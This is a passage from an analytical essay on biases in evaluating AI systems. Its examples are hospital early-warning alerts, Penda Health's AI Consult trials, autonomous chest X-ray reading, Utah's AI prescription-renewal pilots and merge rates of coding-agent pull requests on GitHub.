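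The bias can be much larger when the window is longer and the outcome is sudden. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a Korean study from 2026, 2,906 ward patients triggered an alert. Those whom clinicians reassessed or treated within 24 hours were the AI-guided group, and the rest were counted as usual care. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the AI-guided group and 2.07% of the usual-care group, with an adjusted risk ratio of 0.54.

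Those percentages correspond to about 15 arrests among 1,409 patients and 31 among 1,497. Under the study's definition, a patient whose heart stopped two hours after the alert, before anyone had responded, is counted in the usual-care group. If clinicians would have seen eight of the 31 within the day had the arrest not come first, moving those eight to the other group would leave 23 arrests in each and almost no difference in risk. Eight seems quite possible, because the system is designed to identify patients whose hearts may soon stop.

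### Comparing wards instead of responses

To avoid bias from clinicians' choices about which alerts to act on, researchers can compare all patients treated with the system in place with all those treated without it, as in the intention-to-treat comparisons of cars. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) did this for 164,761 admissions at three Korean hospitals that introduced an alert system at different times. With the system, cardiac arrests on the wards were 21% less frequent (range 4% to 35%) and deaths in hospital were 15% less frequent (range 10% to 21%).

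These figures don't depend on which alerts clinicians answered, so they are better evidence for a hospital deciding whether to buy such a system. But with only three hospitals, other improvements in care made around the same time could explain some of the difference. Changes in care directives could also affect the figures, because a patient with an order not to resuscitate may die without anyone recording a cardiac arrest.

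Random assignment also deals with that problem, but there are few trials of sepsis alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, covered 11 studies, only three of which measured what happened in practice as well as accuracy. One was TREWS, another was a before-and-after comparison, and the third was a cluster-randomised trial at a single hospital in Thailand. In the Thai trial, about 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with 60% under standard care. This supports the part of the case for TREWS that says alerts can speed up treatment, but it can't confirm the size of the reduction in deaths.

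### Patients on either side of the threshold

The alert threshold gives researchers another way to compare similar patients. A patient whose score peaks at 64.8 is probably about as ill as one whose score peaks at 65.2, but only the second triggers an alert. In a *regression discontinuity* analysis, the researcher fits one line to the outcomes of patients below the threshold and another to the outcomes of those above it. If the two lines reach the threshold at different heights, and nothing else changes at that score, the alert is the likely cause of the difference.

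For example, suppose the risk of deterioration rises by one percentage point for each point of the score, and an alert lowers it by 8 percentage points. The line for patients below the threshold runs from 21% at a score of 58 to 28% at 65, and the line for those above it runs from 20% at 65 to 27% at 72. The drop at the threshold is the full 8 points. If patients are spread evenly over these scores, the average risk is 24.5% below the threshold and 23.5% above it. These averages differ by only 1 point because the patients with alerts were sicker to begin with.

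*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the Stanford system. The hospital had set the threshold at 65. At that level, about one alert in five was correct, and the alerts caught about one in five of the patients who deteriorated. After an alert, the nurse and doctor were supposed to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps.

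The study covered 9,938 patients in four general medical units between January 2021 and November 2022. The main analysis used the 963 patients whose highest score was within 7 points of the threshold. At the threshold, the alert reduced the chance of an escalation in care by 10.4 percentage points (range 0.8 to 20.1). An escalation meant a call to the hospital's rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

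Gallo and colleagues checked the main assumptions. Scores didn't bunch on one side of 65, and patients just above and below it were similar in age and other illnesses. Before the hospital introduced the alerts, when the software calculated scores without showing them to staff, there was no clear jump at 65 (2.7 points higher, with a range from 3.7 lower to 9.1 higher). The comparison groups patients by score, not by whether staff responded, so it includes patients above the threshold whose alerts nobody acted on.

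The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. When the band was widened to more than 9 points on either side, the range included zero. The estimate for deaths in hospital was 0.4 points lower, with a range from 6.4 lower to 5.6 higher, so the study doesn't show whether the alerts saved lives. Two of the three kinds of escalation are also decisions by staff. If a nurse and doctor have already met because of the alert, they may see less need to call the rapid response team, which would reduce escalations even if the patient was just as ill.

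Using each patient's highest score is also a problem because a successful response to an alert could stop the score from rising further. Gallo and colleagues found no sign that this had distorted the results, and expected any such bias to make the alerts look less effective.

The 10.4-point estimate applies only to patients with scores near the alert threshold of 65. Of the 771 patients with complete background data who reached the threshold, the main analysis leaves out the 421 (55%) whose highest score was more than 7 points above it. An alert may add little for these patients if their doctors can already see that they are deteriorating, while patients far below the threshold may have too little risk to reduce. The estimate therefore doesn't measure the effect across all patients who qualify for an alert, or across all patients. It is most useful to a hospital considering a small change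 to the threshold, say from 65 to 63.

### Asking the AI about hard cases

When clinicians choose when to consult an AI, their selection of cases often biases comparisons against it. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, introduced AI Consult in February 2024. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians clicked a button to send visit notes to one of OpenAI's language models, which returned advice.

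Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that clinicians used the AI tool in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, and that the share rose from 4% to 47%. In interviews, six staff members said they relied on it only for complex or ambiguous cases, 18 used it for many tasks, and ten used it occasionally, often to confirm a decision. Clinicians seemed more likely to consult it when a case looked complex or chronic, or when they wanted a second opinion.

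As with open surgery for kidney stones, a large share of hard cases can make the AI's record look worse than that of unassisted care, even if the AI prevents errors in every kind of visit. Nobody has measured how strongly clinicians at Penda tended to consult it for hard cases. The evidence for this tendency comes from interviews, and the usage logs that Obong’o and colleagues analysed did not include case difficulty. Overconfidence could weaken the tendency, because clinicians who wrongly think a case is simple won't ask for help. Their mistakes then count against unassisted care.

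Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* about their own review of 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the first version of the system. Physicians found safety concerns in 37% of the clinicians' initial notes and potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the AI's responses. Neither percentage is a good guide to ordinary visits, because the review had no comparison group and covered only visits where the clinician asked for the longest form of advice. That option accounted for 15% of all requests in the data from Obong’o and colleagues, and one clinician they interviewed preferred it for complex cases.

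### AI Consult on every visit

In January 2025, Penda introduced a second version that runs whether or not the clinician asks for it. Each time a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model checks the notes so far. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks optional advice. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still ignore the advice.

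*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the introduction of an AI decision support tool at 15 Penda clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. After some clinicians left, 57 had access and 49 did not. The paper's headline figure is 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and chose the 108 physicians who rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool.

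The table covers the main study period, starting in March. We calculated the error rates in the middle columns from the relative and absolute reductions in the paper.

| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI Consult | Visits with an error, with AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
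| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7–18%) |

The tool ran on every visit, so clinicians did not choose when to consult it, but they could still ignore its warnings. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. Penda could measure this in the group without access because the software also ran there silently. After managers began coaching staff and showing clinicians how they compared with colleagues, the share fell to 20% in the group with access and stayed at about 40% in the group without it. Treatment errors fell by only 4% in the first month, which was compatible with no effect. The later 13% reduction therefore reflects the combined effect of the tool and Penda's campaign to get clinicians to use it.

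Korom and colleagues also looked separately at visits with at least one red alert, where diagnostic errors fell by 32%. That figure is harder to interpret than the 16% reduction for all visits because clinicians with the tool learned to avoid red alerts. The share of their visits that started with one fell from 45% to 35%. The visits that still triggered an alert may have been harder or involved weaker clinicians, so the two groups were no longer alike.

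Fewer errors in the notes don't necessarily mean healthier patients, because the tool may lead clinicians to write down things they would have done anyway. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered.

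### The randomised trial at Penda

A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), used patients' health as its main outcome. It randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The tool again ran automatically. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

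In the raw counts, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the AI. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, they were 23% lower, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. An uneven mix of clinics probably explains at least part of the reversal. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic saw 2% and 13%. Randomising about a hundred clinicians across 16 clinics can leave differences like these, even though nobody chose when to use the AI. The 2025 study split the clinicians within each clinic, which makes such imbalances less likely.

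Independent physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and again found better records in the AI group, where the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were both about 1.7 times as high. The trial supports the earlier finding about the quality of notes and plans, but doesn't establish that patients recovered more often. It was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a modest reduction. Agweyu and colleagues report simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

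Penda could reach that number. The 2025 study used routine records to collect data on about 40,000 visits in 11 weeks, so a similar study could pass 100,000 in a little over six months. The new study would need a more reliable way to learn what happened to patients than phone calls, which most patients don't answer.

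## Medical AI that decides only the cases it is sure of

In the hospitals and clinics described so far, clinicians decided when to consult an AI or act on its alerts. Some medical software instead decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a doctor. Regulators can also limit an AI to simple work, as Utah did when it let one renew prescriptions from a fixed list. Either way, the AI gets the easier cases, so its error rate will usually be lower than that of the doctors who handle the rest.

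### Coverage and selective risk

*Coverage* is the share of all cases that the AI decides, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those cases. An AI that reads X-rays might score each scan for how likely it is to be normal and sign off only those that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold sends more of the doubtful scans to a radiologist, so coverage falls. Selective risk falls too if scans with higher scores are in fact more likely to be normal.

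A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 scans, 600 easy and 400 hard. Radiologists misread 1% of the easy scans and 10% of the hard ones, for 46 errors, or 4.6% overall. An AI that reads only the easy scans and misreads 1.5% of them seems about three times as good as the radiologists, but it makes nine errors where they would have made six. The radiologists now read only the hard scans, so their error rate rises to 10% even though they read as well as before. A manager who compared the two error rates might well decide to give the AI more scans.

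The next table shows what would happen at other thresholds if the AI made one error on the 300 scans it is surest of and erred on 20% of the hard scans.

| Threshold (invented) | Scans the AI decides | AI errors (selective risk) | Radiologists' errors on the same scans | Radiologists' error rate on the rest | Total errors, AI and radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0 | – | – | 4.6% | 46 |
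| Strict | 300 | 1 (0.3%) | 3 | 6.1% | 44 |
| Medium | 600 | 9 (1.5%) | 6 | 10% | 49 |
| Loose | 700 | 29 (4.1%) | 16 | 10% | 59 |

Only the strict threshold makes the hospital safer. At the loose threshold, the hospital makes 13 more errors than it did without the AI, yet the AI's 4.1% error rate still looks better than the radiologists' original 4.6%. The AI should stop taking scans at the point where radiologists would do better on the next one. Selective risk doesn't show where that point is, because it is an average over all the scans the AI has taken.

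### Signing off normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are the main test of this idea in radiology, because they are common and many show nothing wrong. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial system on past scans from Danish hospitals. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, the sample had 1,100 abnormal scans and 429 normal ones. The AI's sensitivity, the share of abnormal scans it did not pass as normal, was 99.1%, compared with about 72% for the radiologists' original reports.

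This comparison is much less favourable to the AI than it looks. According to HealthITAnalytics' *AI Could Safely Automate Some X-ray Interpretation*, the AI could have signed off 7.8% of the scans. It would have sent nearly all the others to a radiologist. Every abnormal scan that the AI passed on counts as detected in the 99.1%, while the radiologists had to name the abnormality in a final report. By this measure, an AI that passed on every scan would have a sensitivity of 100% but be useless.

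Using the AI would probably not have reduced the number of abnormal scans missed across the whole service. The AI missed about 10 and the radiologists about 300. If the hospitals had let the AI sign off its 7.8%, radiologists would still have read the other 1,090 abnormal scans, and would presumably have missed about as many of them as before. The total number of misses would have stayed the same or risen by up to 10, depending on how many of the AI's 10 the radiologists had also missed. The matched human comparison is the number of those 10 that the radiologists missed, which cannot be calculated from either sensitivity.

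The 10 misses also make up roughly 8% of the scans that the AI would have signed off. This selective risk is high for such a sensitive AI because 72% of the patients in the sample had abnormal scans. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports a share of between 1% and 20% in routine screening. If the same AI screened 1,000 people, 50 of whom had abnormal scans, and remained as accurate on each kind of scan, it would sign off about 266 normal scans and miss fewer than one abnormal scan on average. Coverage would rise from 8% to 27%, and selective risk would fall to about 0.2%. Radiologists' clean reports would also be more reliable in routine screening, for the same reason, so the human benchmark has to come from the same kind of patients as the AI's results.

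Coverage varies in this way in real samples. In the Danish study, coverage was 11.6% among outpatients, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023). In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, an AI identified half of the normal scans, but only 29% of all scans were normal, so it would have saved radiologists 15% of their reports.

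Plesner's group did another study in 2024, using scans from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals to look for the right threshold. Depending on the setting, the AI could correctly clear between 24.5% and 52.7% of the normal scans. HCPLive mistakenly gives this as a share of all chest X-rays. According to RSNA, the higher figure corresponds to about a fifth of all scans. The researchers also graded how serious each miss was, which matters because a radiologist may leave a harmless old scar out of a report on purpose. Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* reports that the AI often had fewer critical misses than physicians, though its rate of critical misses was over 1% when its sensitivity was 95.4%.

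### A silent trial in 2026

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a *silent trial* at several centres, in which an AI scored patients' scans as they arrived but nobody acted on the results. The AI labelled 20% of scans as normal. Radiologists' reports agreed for 94% of those, which suggests a selective risk of 6%. But when experts reviewed the disagreements, they attributed 412 of them to errors by the software that had converted the written reports into labels. The experts found 31 clinically significant misses, and the estimated miss rate was 0.05%.

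If the 0.05% is a share of all scans, the trial covered about 62,000 scans, and the AI would have signed off about 12,400 of them. The 31 misses would then be 0.25% of the scans it signed off, five times the published rate. Still, counting only clinically significant misses lowers selective risk from 6% to well below 1%. The definition of a miss therefore affects the result at least as much as the definition of a crash does in driving. An earlier British evaluation, previewed in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, also used language software to classify 82,761 reports, so similar labelling mistakes could have affected it.

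The silent trial can't show whether radiologists would have done better on the same scans, because the researchers judged the AI against the radiologists' own reports. If both the AI and the radiologist missed a tumour, the scan never came up for review. To measure human errors on the scans the AI cleared, a second group of radiologists would have to read a sample of them without seeing the original reports.

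In December 2025, radiologists were still debating whether to allow autonomous reading at all. Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* describes a session at RSNA's annual meeting where Eun Kyoung Hong of Stanford set out conditions that included zero hallucination, a standard no human reader could meet. Another radiologist compared the AI to the machines that count white blood cells, whose results pathologists don't recheck. This comparison supports automation in principle more than it supports any particular system, because hospitals can test a cell counter against a known sample much more easily than they can establish what a chest X-ray really shows.

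### Utah's prescribing pilots

In Utah, the state and the companies limit the AI's scope before any patient arrives. Since January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew about 190 common medicines. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. However, Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out that it includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that needs blood tests to be used safely.

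The AI then makes a second selection by passing doubtful requests to a doctor. In the first five months it recommended renewal in 72% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctronic's physicians reviewed every case and agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They considered 31% of the referrals, or about 9% of all cases, overly cautious. If Doctronic could pick out exactly those cases, it could raise coverage to about 81% without harm, but a looser threshold would probably also let through some requests that needed a doctor.

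Doctronic has also publicised a figure of 97% agreement, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. The second physician reviewed only the 9% of cases in which the first wanted more information. If the second had also reviewed the rest and queried 9% of those, only 83% of the AI's recommendations would have satisfied both. The first physician's 91% is the more natural measure of agreement with a doctor.

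Medical Economics (2026) reports a still higher figure from before the launch, a 99.2% match between the AI's treatment plans and physicians' in 500 urgent care cases. It also reports that this result helped persuade Utah officials to proceed. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the AI can judge whether a patient should stay on a blood pressure drug for another three months.

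Later data suggest much lower coverage. Of 2,317 requests between January and September, the AI completed fewer than 600, or at most 26%, according to Nonalgorithmic's summary of an investigation by local journalists. Part of the gap between this and the 72% may come from people who gave up halfway or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list, but the published figures don't explain it. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. If all 13 were among the renewals the AI completed, its selective risk was at least 2% by that standard.

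The newer pilot is even narrower. Nolla Health's AI issues first prescriptions, but only for topical acne treatments. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the app scores the severity of a patient's acne from photographs, and that severe or complex cases go to a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. Doctors approve each of the first 100 prescriptions, review the next 400 after the AI has issued them, and then check only a sample of the rest.

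The pilot began in October 2026, and neither Nolla nor the state appears to have published results yet. The first stage will be too small to reveal much about rare errors. Even if doctors found nothing wrong with any of the 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. After 500 prescriptions with no errors found, the upper limit would be about 0.6%.

### Finding a fair human record

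Doctors' overall prescribing record would be a poor benchmark for either pilot. It includes new diagnoses, dangerous drugs and patients with several illnesses, so an AI that only renews prescriptions or prescribes acne cream should have a lower error rate.

A fair benchmark for Nolla would be what doctors prescribe for patients with mild to moderate acne when they can choose from the same topical treatments. Someone other than the AI should decide which patients have mild to moderate acne. If the app mistakes severe acne or another skin disease for mild acne, that selection error should count against it. Nolla's agreement with the state allows the company to share de-identified patient records with vetted auditors, so an outside comparison seems feasible.

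Prescription renewals are harder to match with a human comparison because people get them in many ways. In its memorandum, the Utah office compares the AI with telehealth doctors who have never met the patient, clinicians who work through a queue of refill requests, and pharmacists, who can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. It argues that they often lack full medical records too. But it acknowledges that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, while Doctronic's AI has only a text conversation and a pharmacy database. Telehealth and queued renewals of the same drugs are probably the closest match.

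Patients also choose whether to use the service, and the office concedes that this creates an "unknown self-selection bias". Some may be stable patients who want to save a trip. Others may be among the 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider, and may not have had their condition checked for years. The AI's record would look better with more of the first group and worse with more of the second.

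The best comparison with humans so far comes from slides the state prepared for its medical licensing board. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This compares the AI with doctors on the same requests, so differences in difficulty can't distort it. However, the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's kidneys had begun to fail and the AI never learned of it, the reviewers wouldn't have known either. An AI can only decline the cases that it can tell are hard. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on this problem: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

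Agreement also doesn't measure patients' health. To find out whether patients are safe, the state would have to follow them for some months, count their side effects, hospital visits and missed doses, and do the same for similar patients who renewed in other ways. It would also need to include people who would otherwise have run out of medicine, since helping them is much of the reason for the pilot.

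### Judging the AI and the doctors together

None of this makes it wrong for an AI to choose its cases. Declining the hard ones can be the safest design available. If the AI in the invented hospital had to read all 1,000 scans, it would make 89 errors, compared with 49 when it reads the easy ones and radiologists read the others. An evaluation that penalised it for low coverage would push its maker towards the more dangerous version. A hospital should judge the AI by the error rate of the whole service:

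combined error rate = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × doctors' error rate on the remaining cases

For the medium threshold this is 0.6 × 1.5% + 0.4 × 10%, or 4.9%, slightly worse than the 4.6% without AI. But this assumes that radiologists read the hard scans no better when they have 60% fewer scans to read. If the extra time cut their error rate on those scans from 10% to below 9.25%, the hospital would make fewer errors overall with the AI than without it, even though the AI is worse than the radiologists on every kind of scan. Faster reports would be another benefit, which error rates don't measure.

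Silent trials can't show whether radiologists would improve that much, because they leave the radiologists' work unchanged. A hospital group could find out by letting the AI sign off scans in randomly chosen weeks and counting missed findings and delays across all patients, including those whose scans the AI didn't decide. Researchers in the Swedish breast screening trial MASAI similarly compared whole groups of women, though a radiologist still read every scan.

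Once a system is in regular use, the hospital could keep checking it by adding a random sample of the scans it signed off, unmarked, to radiologists' ordinary lists. An expert panel would then review the whole sample, including scans that both the AI and the radiologists had called normal, to measure the errors of each on the same scans. At a miss rate of 0.25%, the sample would need about 12,000 scans to contain 30 misses. Doctronic plans random checks in the third phase of its pilot, and could mix in renewals by human clinicians so that reviewers don't know whose decision they are judging.

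## Pull requests by coding agents and by people

A developer using AI first chooses which tasks to give it, much as the German radiologists chose which scans to read with AI, and then decides whether anyone else will see the result.

A *coding agent* is a program that uses a language model to carry out a written task by editing a software project's files, running tests and submitting the changes. On the code-hosting site GitHub, it usually submits them as a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can review before someone merges it into the project. GitHub's records are public, so researchers can count how many pull requests from agents and from people are merged, then look for later reversals, defects and security flaws. Merges are the easiest of these to count, but a merge shows only that someone decided to accept the code, which may still be faulty.

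### Acceptance and the mix of tasks

AIDev is the most widely used collection of such records. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) gathered 456,535 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Devin and Cursor. To compare the agents with people, they used only projects with more than 500 GitHub stars, which left 7,122 requests by agents and about 6,600 by people. The projects had merged 76.8% of the human requests, 65.3% of Codex's, 52.5% of Claude Code's, 51.4% of Cursor's, 48.9% of Devin's and 38.2% of Copilot's.

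A language model used the titles and descriptions of the pull requests to sort them by type. The table shows the main types for people and three of the agents.

| Share of requests | People | Codex | Copilot | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New features | 29.4% | 28.4% | 29.7% | 49.5% |
| Bug fixes | 26.9% | 27.2% | 42.2% | 18.8% |
| Documentation | 7.8% | 21.3% | 9.8% | 13.9% |
| Tests | 2.8% | 9.2% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
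| Routine maintenance and build settings | 22.1% | 4.2% | 5.3% | 4.0% |

Codex's large share of documentation pull requests raises its overall acceptance rate. Projects merged 88.6% of its documentation requests, compared with 76.5% of people's. If documentation made up only 7.8% of Codex's requests, as it does for people, its overall acceptance rate would fall from 65% to about 61%. The human rate barely depends on the documentation share, so adjusting for that share alone widens Codex's shortfall from 11.5 points to about 15.5.

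A full standardisation needs an acceptance rate for every type of task. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) gives these for agents only, so the calculation can compare agents with each other but not with people. It used a later AIDev sample of 33,596 requests in projects with at least 100 stars. The raw rates below come from *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026). The middle column is a new calculation that applies the human mix of tasks to each agent, using the same method as for Autopilot's road types. The last column is from *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which included only closed requests that someone other than the author had reviewed or commented on.

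| Requests merged | Raw | At the human task mix | Only requests with outside feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 83% | 83% | 78% |
| Cursor | 65% | 66% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 63% | 72% |
| Devin | 54% | 53% | 62% |
| Copilot | 43% | 44% | 68% |

Adjusting the merge rates to the human task mix doesn't change the ranking. Only Claude Code's rate changes by more than about a percentage point, and its gain depends heavily on 22 maintenance and build requests. Restricting the sample to requests with outside feedback makes far more difference. Copilot's rate rises from 43% to 68%, which puts it ahead of Devin. The rise is partly because the raw rates count requests that were still open as not merged.

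Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that projects merged 76.8% of closed pull requests from agents and 82.8% of those from people. Codex submitted 65% of the agent requests in the sample, so the pooled agent rate mostly reflects Codex. Projects merged only 51% of the closed requests from the other four agents.

### The same developers and the same projects

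Agents and people also work in different projects, and some projects accept nearly everything. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares 567 Claude Code requests with 567 human requests by the same developers in the same 157 projects. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code requests and 91.0% of the human requests. Matching the requests in this way removes most differences between developers and projects, but it doesn't account for why developers used Claude Code on some tasks and not others. Among merged requests, 18.8% of those from Claude Code involved tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones.

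The largest comparison within projects is of infrastructure code, the files that set up servers, networks and access rights. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) covers 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026, so its data include much newer agents than AIDev, which ends in August 2025 even in its enlarged version (*AIDev*, 2026). The study separates "disclosed" agents, which open or sign the request themselves, from "silent" ones, where a developer opens the request but its saved changes (*commits*) carry traces of an agent.

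| | Silent agents | Disclosed agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests merged (people: 78.9%) | 87.4% | 76.3% |
| Raw difference from people | +8.5 points | −2.6 points |
| Adjusted for size, software tool and month | +6.2 points | −4.2 points |
| Also comparing only within the same project | −4.0 points | −10.4 points |

Silent agents look better than people overall but worse within the same project, a reversal like the one in the kidney stone data. Developers use silent agents mostly in projects with high acceptance rates. Projects with pull requests from silent agents merged 86.2% of human requests, while other projects merged 75.6%.

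The type of change explains almost none of this gap. In the part of the data that Barrak and colleagues sorted by type, the human acceptance rate is 88.8%. Weighting the human rates for each type by the disclosed agents' mix gives a matched benchmark of 88.3%. In the study's regression on that sample, disclosed agents were still 8.4 points below people within projects after adjusting for the type of change.

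Adjusting for size is more debatable. The median silent-agent request changes 302 lines, while the median human request changes 71. If agents write more code than a task needs, the extra length is a result of using them, and comparing only requests of equal length leaves out part of the extra work they create for reviewers.

### Who decides to merge

The person who submits a pull request is often the one who accepts it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that submitters themselves merged 77.5% of the agent requests that were merged and 57.6% of the human ones. Rahman and colleagues found no review comments on 98.2% of Codex's requests. Codex's high acceptance rate may therefore come partly from developers approving work they had asked for.

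Agents that submit from their own accounts have the opposite problem. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 1,059 agent requests with 953 human ones reviewed by the same maintainers. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agent requests and 53% of the human ones. Projects merged 95% of the approved agent requests and 96% of the approved human ones. Among requests without that approval, 61% of the human ones were merged, usually by their authors, but only 12% of the agent ones were.

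These figures imply overall acceptance rates of about 41% for agents and 80% for people. If unapproved agent requests had been merged as often as unapproved human ones, the agents' rate would have been about 73%. Most of the gap therefore comes from unapproved requests, where many human authors can merge their own work. Some of the unapproved agent requests surely should have been rejected, so 73% isn't an estimate of the quality of the agents' work.

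### Difficulty within a task type

Task type is a weak measure of difficulty. A "bug fix" can mean correcting a misspelled label or tracking down a fault that appears once a week on one customer's server. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) reports that AI-written code is concentrated in tests, documentation, boilerplate and the code that connects components, while people still write most of the core logic and security-critical settings. Developers probably divide the work within each task type between AI and people in a similar way.

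Suppose projects merge 90% of easy fixes and 60% of hard ones, whoever writes them. If 80% of the agent's fixes are easy but only 40% of people's are, the agent's acceptance rate for bug fixes is 84% and the human rate is 72%. Standardising by task type would not remove this 12-point difference, because all of these tasks are bug fixes. The bias could also favour people, if developers give agents the tasks they have failed at themselves. Trials that randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI avoid the problem.

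The task mix also depends on whether researchers look at pull requests or at commits that agents save directly to a project. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) compared the two for Devin. New features made up 45% of its classified pull requests but 21% of its direct commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. Pull requests alone therefore don't show everything that developers use Devin for.

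### Attempts that nobody sees

Developers can discard an agent's failed attempt before opening a pull request, so it never enters the public record. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and gets 60 right. The developer discards 30 of the 40 failures and submits the other 70 results. If reviewers accept only the 60 correct ones, the agent's acceptance rate is 86%, although it succeeded at 60% of its tasks.

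*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much goes missing. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their conversations with coding agents. Only 59.4% of the code that the agents wrote survived into commits, and developers chose not to keep most of the rest. The discarded share isn't a failure rate, because a successful session can include abandoned drafts, and people delete drafts of their own too. Even these logs may omit sessions that developers abandoned. The average session scored 73 out of 100 for success, and Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would be 59 if missing abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and scored zero.

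Checking before submission may also explain why, in the infrastructure data, projects merged 86.6% of pull requests containing Copilot's work when a developer submitted them but 70.3% when Copilot opened them itself. The developers may have discarded the bad attempts, though they may also have worked in projects that accept more pull requests.

### AI work in the human group

A pull request without an agent's name on it may still be the work of a bot or coding agent. Among the infrastructure requests that seemed to come from people, Barrak and colleagues found that 32.9% came from older kinds of bot, which mostly update software versions automatically. Of the rest, 12.3% contained traces of a coding agent.

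Leaving both in the human group would have reversed one of the main comparisons. Based on the published counts, the "human" acceptance rate would have been about 71% instead of 79%, because projects merge only about half of the bots' requests. Disclosed agents, at 76.3%, would then have looked better than people. AIDev's human group may have some of the same problem. It excludes requests from known coding agents, but a large share of the remaining requests are routine maintenance, which suggests that some may come from update bots.

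Hidden AI use is harder to remove. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code by combining several detection methods, but searching for its own account found only 3.3% of them. A count based on pull requests also missed 79% of the projects where commits showed that developers were using it. Code that a developer copies from an AI without leaving a trace still counts as human in all these studies. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) finds that agents are already ubiquitous in its sample of new projects and that a significant amount of their activity is still undetected.

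If hidden AI work fares as well as labelled AI work, contamination shrinks the measured difference in a simple way:

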